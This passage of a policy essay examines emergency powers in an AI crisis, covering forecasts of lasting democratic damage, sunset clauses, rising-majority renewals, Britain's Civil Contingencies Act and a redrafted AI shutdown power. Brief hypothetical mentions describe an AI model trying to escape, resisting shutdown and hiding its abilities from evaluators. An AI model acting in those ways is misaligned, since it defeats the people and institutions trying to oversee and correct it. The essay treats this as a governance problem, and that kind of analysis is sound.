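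| Chance of lasting damage, given emergency rule | Total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 13.9% |

All three values are defensible. American presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, almost all of them without lasting damage to the courts or Congress, which supports 5 percent or less. But most of those declarations only imposed sanctions on foreigners, and emergency rule in an AI crisis would be much bigger. Someone who thinks American courts and elections are already weak could reasonably choose 50 percent. Better evidence on this input would improve the estimate more than another argument about when a dangerous AI system will arrive.

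### When the triggers are connected

The three triggers are unlikely to be independent. Fear of China might lead a company to skip safety tests, which would make an incident more likely. An incident at a Chinese laboratory might reveal how advanced its models were and start an arms-race scare.

The effect of such a connection depends on what happens when two crises occur together. In the table, the chance of an incident is 30 percent and the chance of an arms-race scare is 25 percent. If they are independent, both happen in 7.5 percent of futures. Suppose instead that both happen in 15 percent of futures, while the overall chance of each stays the same. If each crisis still leads to emergency rule and lasting damage as often as it would alone, the total falls only from 9.5 to 9.4 percent, because more of the damage overlaps in the same futures.

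However, two crises at once could easily be worse than the two separately. A government might feel it had no time to go through Congress, and opponents might be afraid to object. By the table's figures, a future with both crises has a 28 percent chance of lasting damage. If the real figure were 50 percent, and both crises happened in 15 percent of futures, the total chance of lasting damage would rise to 12.6 percent. Some historical evidence supports this kind of interaction, since governments have been more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis.

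Steps within a path can also be connected. Suppose the next president is equally likely to be cautious or ruthless. In an arms-race scare, a cautious president has a 30 percent chance of turning to emergency rule and then a 10 percent chance of doing lasting damage. For a ruthless president, both chances are 70 percent. Multiplying the averages in the table, 50 and 40 percent, gives a 20 percent chance of lasting damage after a scare. The correct figure is 26 percent, because a ruthless president is more likely to declare the emergency. That raises the arms-race path from 5 to 6.5 percent. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the damage likely under the kind of president who chooses emergency rule, who may be quite unlike the average president.

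### Where such estimates go wrong

Historians write far more about Weimar Germany than about emergencies like the one the United States declared to impose sanctions over Burundi, so people who know emergency rule from history books tend to think it usually ends badly. Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they choose cases. The Israel Democracy Institute studied emergency powers in five countries whose democracies were declining, including India and Hungary. That is a sensible way to learn how leaders use such powers, but it can't show how often emergencies lead to decline, and the institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down. The 853 declarations in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* are a much better starting point for estimating how often emergencies go wrong.

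A detailed story also tends to feel more likely than it is. *AI 2027* is persuasive partly because each event leads naturally to the next, but every added event makes the whole story less likely. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of following the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent.

Event trees can also produce the opposite error. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump an even chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages was strong evidence that he would survive the later ones, so the chances for the later stages should have been much higher. Similarly, in an AI crisis, if a president has already seized data centres and ignored a court order, the estimated chance of lasting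 damage should be higher than it would be for a typical president.

A tree also omits any path that nobody thought to include. In both endings of *AI 2027*, democratic institutions lose control of AI without a declared emergency, so neither would appear in the table. The 9.5 percent is an estimate for three particular paths, not for the total risk to American democracy.

Past rates are hard to apply to a new kind of crisis. Governments declared about as many emergencies in the first half of 2020 as in the whole of the 2010s, roughly twenty times the usual rate, so a forecast based on the 2010s would have been far too low. The damage to democracy did not grow twenty-fold, since the typical emergency was less harmful during the pandemic. This was probably because so many governments were responding to a real disease that nearly everyone wanted to stop.

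Conditions in the country can change too. Lührmann and Rooney's data end in 2016, and in 2026 V-Dem called the recent decline of American democracy unprecedented, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. A forecaster who accepts that judgment should start with a higher yearly risk than the average democracy had between 1974 and 2016. Recording that adjustment separately from any adjustment for AI lets someone who disagrees with V-Dem about the United States, or doubts that AI will make emergencies last longer, change one number and keep the rest.

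## Rules that make emergency powers end

Legislators have little control over whether an AI crisis happens, but they can decide in advance how emergency powers end. Their choices affect the chance that emergency rule does lasting damage, which is the most uncertain number in a forecast. An American president can extend an emergency by signing a renewal each year, while opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it. Under most proposed reforms, the powers would lapse unless the people who want to keep them win a vote or persuade a judge.

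### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The power can end without anyone agreeing that the crisis is over, which is useful in an arms race or any other emergency with no obvious end. Most of Britain's temporary coronavirus powers ended this way in 2022.

Legislatures often extend emergency powers that were due to expire. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to a week without charge. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. In the United States, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005.

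The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests a limit of four to five years for laws that Congress passes after a crisis. One of its examples is the 2001 authorization to use military force, which has no end date and which presidents still relied on two decades later. An AI law also needs an end date for the power it grants, and four years may be suitable. Each order issued under the law needs a much earlier end date, because few AI companies could survive four years with their main model offline.

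### Expiry unless Congress approves

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a president's emergency declaration would lapse after 30 days unless both chambers of Congress approved it, and Congress would have to renew it every year. If Congress did not approve, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Republican Senator Mike Lee sponsored a 2023 version that Democrat Richard Blumenthal supported, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports that the bill passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody had reintroduced it by May 2026.

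If emergencies lapsed after a month unless Congress approved them, the 2019 border wall emergency would probably have ended, since majorities in both chambers voted to terminate it. But in February 2025 the Senate voted 52–47 against ending President Trump's energy emergency. A president whose party controls Congress could probably get a similar emergency approved.

The bill exempts most emergencies that only impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies in November 2026, so without the exemption, a yearly vote on each would mean about one vote a week. Congress would probably bundle them into one bill that few members read. But the exemption could cover the existing emergencies over cyberattacks and rival countries' technology, which are the closest to AI.

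In the Brennan Center's *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*, Weiser (2026) also favours a 30-day limit. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022) proposed 20 days for most declarations and 90 for those under IEEPA. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would allow 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session.

A very short time limit can force a vote when fear is greatest. Congress authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks, by 98–0 in the Senate and 420–1 in the House. An early vote can stop a president from inventing an emergency, but a later vote is more likely to test whether a real emergency still requires the same powers.

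### Ackerman's rising majorities

The usual objection to renewal votes is that they become routine. Israel has been under a state of emergency since May 1948. Its parliament has had to renew it at least once a year since the 1990s, and has kept doing so. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, offers some contrary evidence. It told Congress that once members began reviewing emergencies in 2019, they took bipartisan action to end them in nearly every case. But members had chosen which emergencies to challenge, and they left most of the sanctions alone.

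In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

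An emergency would reach the 80 percent stage after about seven months. From then on, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it by voting no, whereas ending an emergency over a presidential veto now takes 67.

Turkey's parliament approved the 2016 emergency by 346 votes to 115, with 63 percent of its 550 members in favor. If Ackerman's rule had applied to the full membership, the government would have fallen short of the 70 percent threshold in about January 2017, three months before the referendum on the executive presidency. This assumes that the government would have obeyed the rule and gained no more votes.

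The rule would have made less difference in France. Few deputies turned up to vote on the extension of May 2016, and they split 46–20, which would have fallen just short of a 70 percent requirement if only votes cast were counted. But after the attack in Nice that July, 95 percent of those voting in the National Assembly backed another extension, 489–26. Requiring rising majorities can end emergency powers when the legislature is divided, but it does little when nearly every member is afraid to vote no.

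Ackerman's supermajority requirements give a minority a great deal of power. If a dangerous AI system were still uncontained after seven months, its developer would need to win over only 21 senators to lift the restrictions. A very large majority may also be able to abolish the rule. Viktor Orbán's 137 votes in March 2020 were 69 percent of Hungary's parliament, too few to meet Ackerman's later thresholds but enough to amend the constitution.

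South Africa's constitution lets a state of emergency run for 21 days, after which the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent. For Covid-19, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It lasted just over two years.

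### Separating the declarer from the user

Clinton Rossiter wanted somebody other than the holder of emergency powers to decide when they begin and end. Germany adopted this principle in 1968 for a "state of defence", its constitutional term for an emergency caused by armed attack. The federal government must request the declaration, and the Bundestag must agree by two-thirds of the votes cast, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a smaller joint committee can decide instead. If an attack has begun and none of these bodies can act, the state of defence counts as already declared. Germany has never used the procedure.

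Requiring someone other than the leader to declare an emergency is not enough if that person will sign whatever the leader requests. India's president signed the 1975 declaration late in the evening at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's request, and her cabinet heard about it the next morning.

In an AI crisis, one office could establish the technical facts while another gave the order. For example, a government testing laboratory might determine whether a model had tried to escape, and a minister would decide whether to shut it down. The laboratory would need its own access to the model, or it would have to rely on the minister's or the company's account. Its head would also need some protection from dismissal, which is hard to guarantee in the United States now that presidents can remove the heads of expert agencies.

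### Courts that rule in time

Courts can rule quickly when the law requires it, but speed is of limited use if judges accept almost any reason the government gives. A French administrative judge has 48 hours to rule on an urgent claim that officials have seriously and obviously violated a fundamental freedom. In December 2015, environmental activists used this procedure to challenge emergency house arrest orders that kept them away from the Paris climate conference. France's highest administrative court agreed that house arrest was normally urgent enough for a fast hearing, but upheld the orders.

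Somin and Braver therefore want "strong, nondeferential judicial review" (abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). They would let courts examine whether IEEPA sanctions respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat", as the statute requires.

A court ruling has more force when the government's authority is about to expire. After the September 11 attacks, Britain's Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004, the country's highest court ruled that this violated human rights. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but this power was due to lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, so ministers could not simply ignore the ruling. The ruling took three years, and the government replaced detention with restrictions on suspects' movements, which kept some of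 the power in a milder form.

A 2026 article in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a rule called authority-matching. If a specific statute would ordinarily cover a president's action, courts would presume that a broad emergency statute gives no new power to take it. If Congress passed a careful law on AI shutdowns, a president could not easily avoid its limits by invoking IEEPA. The rule might not have stopped June's order against Anthropic, because that order probably rested on an export law that requires no emergency.

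### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's general emergency law combines several of these designs. Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) explains that Part 2 of the Act lets the government make temporary emergency regulations without asking Parliament first. The government must meet a "triple lock":

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
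- The new rules are necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or mitigating some part of it.
- The rules are appropriate and proportionate.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as possible. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days at the latest even with approval. The government can then make new regulations for another 30 days, but both Houses must approve those within seven days too. If either House is in recess, its members must return. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or conscript anyone.

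The Act's definition of an emergency includes serious damage to human welfare caused by disruption to services such as communications or supplies of money or energy. The invented payment network breakdown would have qualified, but under Part 2 that prime minister would have needed 13 sets of regulations to rule by emergency powers for a year, and both Houses would have voted on each set. The Act doesn't limit the number of sets, and a government with a loyal majority could win every vote.

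No government has used Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Cabinet Office says that ministers usually rely on emergency laws for particular sectors, which Parliament has already examined and which the people affected know. That is reasonable, but it can reduce scrutiny. The first Covid lockdown regulations for England took effect on 26 March 2020 under a public health law, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Under Part 2, they would have lapsed about a month before that debate unless both Houses had approved them.

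The government opened a review of the Act in July 2026 and took comments until 4 October. It asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate and whether Part 2 should have a role at the start of a serious emergency. The Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended considering Part 2 as an interim framework until Parliament could pass a more specific law with its own safeguards. The same arrangement could work for AI. For example, a minister might use Part 2 to shut down a data centre that was disrupting the electricity grid, and Parliament would then have a few weeks to pass a replacement law.

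### The War Book

Governments may avoid Part 2 partly because it is strict. Paul Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026) cites legal scholar Clive Walker's view that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis is beyond their control and are reluctant to submit to the Act's checks. Mason contrasts this with the War Book, which Britain maintained and revised from 1911. It gave each department checklists, staffing rosters and instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. By 1939 Britain had both a plan for wartime government and emergency legislation that was "designed to be reversible".

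Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, and the government issued 377 regulations under it during the war. The Act lapsed after a year unless both Houses asked to extend it for another, and it expired in February 1946. By contrast, the law that introduced identity cards in September 1939 was to last until the government declared the emergency over. Police were still demanding the cards in December 1950, when the motorist Clarence Willcock refused to show his. Judges criticized the practice in 1951, and the government abolished the cards the following year.

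The two laws came from the same government and the same war, so comparing them provides good evidence for fixed end dates. The comparison is imperfect because other laws kept many economic controls in force after 1946, and food rationing lasted until 1954.

Officials had assumed that people who had never seen the War Book could put it into operation. Mason quotes a civil servant of the time who called this assumption "fallacious". Britain stopped maintaining the book in 2004. The head of the armed forces confirmed in April 2026 that the government was writing a new one. A Defence Readiness Bill will not come before 2027.

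Mason wants an open debate about the principles behind both, since the detailed plans will be secret. Debate is needed because some of the powers he has in mind could outlast the emergency. He thinks that keeping a public internet running in a major war would require "benign and reversible" versions of Chinese controls, such as keyword filtering and bans on virtual private networks. Engineers could switch such filters off in an afternoon, but the government might not want to. The 1939 planners did not rely on the government's willingness to give up its powers, and planners for an AI crisis should not either.

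### Narrow powers or prepared governments

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that presidents too often treat emergency powers as blank checks. He wants short time limits, partly because they would force a president to use ordinary legislation once Congress has had time to act. He would also bar IEEPA sanctions against democratic allies. In *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*, Somin (2026) endorses most of the center's proposals, even though the center is well to his left.

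Americans for Prosperity Foundation appeals more directly to partisan self-interest. It warns conservatives that a future Democratic president will inherit any powers Trump leaves in place, and points to activists who wanted President Biden to declare a climate emergency. Legislators from either party could act on that argument by passing limits that take effect after the next presidential election, since nobody yet knows whom they will bind.

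Some scholars also defend the use of emergency powers outside national security. Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that governments already use them in economic crises, often because the legislature is deadlocked, and will probably continue. They therefore want courts to have a test for "transformative" measures, which go beyond restoring the situation before the crisis. Under this test, a measure must have real support across parties and institutions, must not burden vulnerable groups unequally, even indirectly, and must have a time limit. The test is meant only for stable democracies with strong courts.

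Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos examine three American cases. Biden's student debt plan and Trump's border wall fail their test, while George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. Congress had not authorized the rescue, but Bush, President-elect Obama and the leaders of both parties supported it.

That case also illustrates the disagreement. A rescue bill had passed the House that December but got only 52 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. Chachko and Linos would count the leaders' agreement in favour of an emergency measure. A defender of strict limits would reply that Congress had considered the measure and not passed it. If AI caused mass unemployment, the same dispute could arise over emergency payments that most legislators supported but could not get through the Senate.

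The consensus test would be less useful for an AI shutdown, which usually aims to restore normal conditions and so fits the older requirement of proportionality. It would be hardest to apply in an arms-race scare, because both parties might agree out of fear. Chachko and Linos expect the protection for vulnerable groups and the time limit to guard against such agreement. If both parties distrusted an AI company, the two safeguards would do little for it, though the time limit would ensure that the measure eventually ended.

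Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, are more worried about a government that cannot respond at all. They think advanced AI may arrive within about ten years and that capable institutions take a long time to build. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but start collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and testing models. They expect the costs to fall mainly on taxpayers.

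Much of this is compatible with narrow emergency powers, since a government that knows which system has failed can issue a narrower order. But Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock also want "flexible authorities" and definitions that regulators can update quickly. Supporters of strict limits would object that an official who can change a definition can enlarge the power. A workable compromise would let regulators update technical thresholds, such as the computing power that brings a model under the law, but leave the grounds for an emergency order to the legislature.

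A testing laboratory could add to the fear of AI catastrophe that Frazier discussed in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) by publishing alarming results, but it could also show that a rumour is false.

### A regulator that needs no emergency

Congress could also give a permanent agency the power to block dangerous models, so that officials would not need to declare an emergency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, that would do this through a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

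| Proposal | Main sponsor or sponsors | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

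A regulator like this could make emergencies rarer, as American drug law suggests. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard", but has done so only once, for the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Ordinary testing, labelling and withdrawal procedures handle almost everything else.

Having a regulator does not always remove the emergency power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill, as introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, including those a company uses only internally.

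Approval before release would also have missed July's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the alert of 27 June. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a crisis in the first year could still lead to improvised orders.

Limited agency capacity is another weakness. In a critique of a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a federal testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and that companies could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would then provide little protection. But if companies had to wait until the tests were complete, an understaffed or hostile centre could delay a release indefinitely.

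The power to block models would be designed to be permanent, and an ordinary permanent power can do more damage than a short-lived emergency one. A licensing system would give a president leverage over AI companies at every major release, not only in a crisis. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials might use that leverage. If a company refused a military contract, officials could fail its next model on a technicality during evaluation.

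Still, that is a reason to control the regulator rather than rely on emergency powers. A company should get a decision by a deadline, written reasons if it is refused a license, and an appeal to judges who can see the test results. Congress should also have to renew the licensing power every few years. Companies and courts would then at least know the rules before a dispute began, which they did not in June.

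### A shutdown power that ends

The following redraft applies these rules to an American shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act would have one Secretary issue an order, reconsider it and decide when to lift it. The redraft divides those decisions among several bodies and requires the government to prove more as time passes.

| Period | Who must agree | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
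| First 48 hours | The Secretary of Homeland Security alone | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is causing serious harm, is about to do so, or is resisting shutdown |
| Until the end of day 7 | A federal testing office outside the Secretary's department | That the office has examined the evidence itself and confirms the technical facts |
| Days 8 to 37 | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit | That the danger probably remains, the order reduces it, and no narrower order would be enough |
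| Days 38 to 67 | The same judges, once only | The same points by clear and convincing evidence, some of it new since the first hearing |
| After day 67 | Congress, by passing a law | Whatever Congress requires |

The order ends if anyone who must agree to it doesn't do so in time. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same evidence. A company that thinks it has fixed the problem can ask the judges to lift the order at any time, and they must answer within five days. The government has to publish its reasons within a week, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

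Judges would handle renewals of an order against one company because such an order depends mainly on evidence, which judges can examine better than 535 legislators can. The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish a named party by statute, so a vote on one company's model could lead to a lawsuit. An order covering several companies would be closer to general emergency rule, so it would lapse after seven days unless both chambers of Congress approved it for 30 days. Any further extension would need 60 percent of each chamber, a threshold South Africa also uses.

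The Secretary could stop, restrict or isolate a system, but could not take its weights or give them to a competitor, since no court could undo that later. The government could order a shutdown only under this law, so the Commerce Department could not bypass it with another private letter. The whole power would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Under these rules, Commerce could not have ordered Anthropic's models offline in June. The Secretary of Homeland Security could have done so for two days if the reported weakness gave reasonable grounds to expect serious harm. The models would then have come back online unless the testing office confirmed the danger. The government wanted several weeks to strengthen its own systems, and it would have had to persuade judges to allow a shutdown that long.

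The Secretary could still act alone, so the first order would take no longer than under the AI Kill Switch Act. The delays would come later, when the government's experts would have to prepare evidence while still dealing with the crisis. Two days may be too short to examine a model that hides its abilities. If the office could not confirm a real danger in time, the model could restart, and the Secretary would need new evidence to stop it again.

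Orders against several companies would face more delay. If a flaw affected every leading model during the August recess, Congress would have a week to return and vote. Members could refuse to return, or fail to agree, while the danger continued. A compulsory recall like Britain's would help bring members back, but it would not help them agree.

No version of the power would be fast enough to stop an attack that takes minutes. Companies would need automatic controls for that, and the Secretary's order would mainly keep a system off after someone had shut it down.
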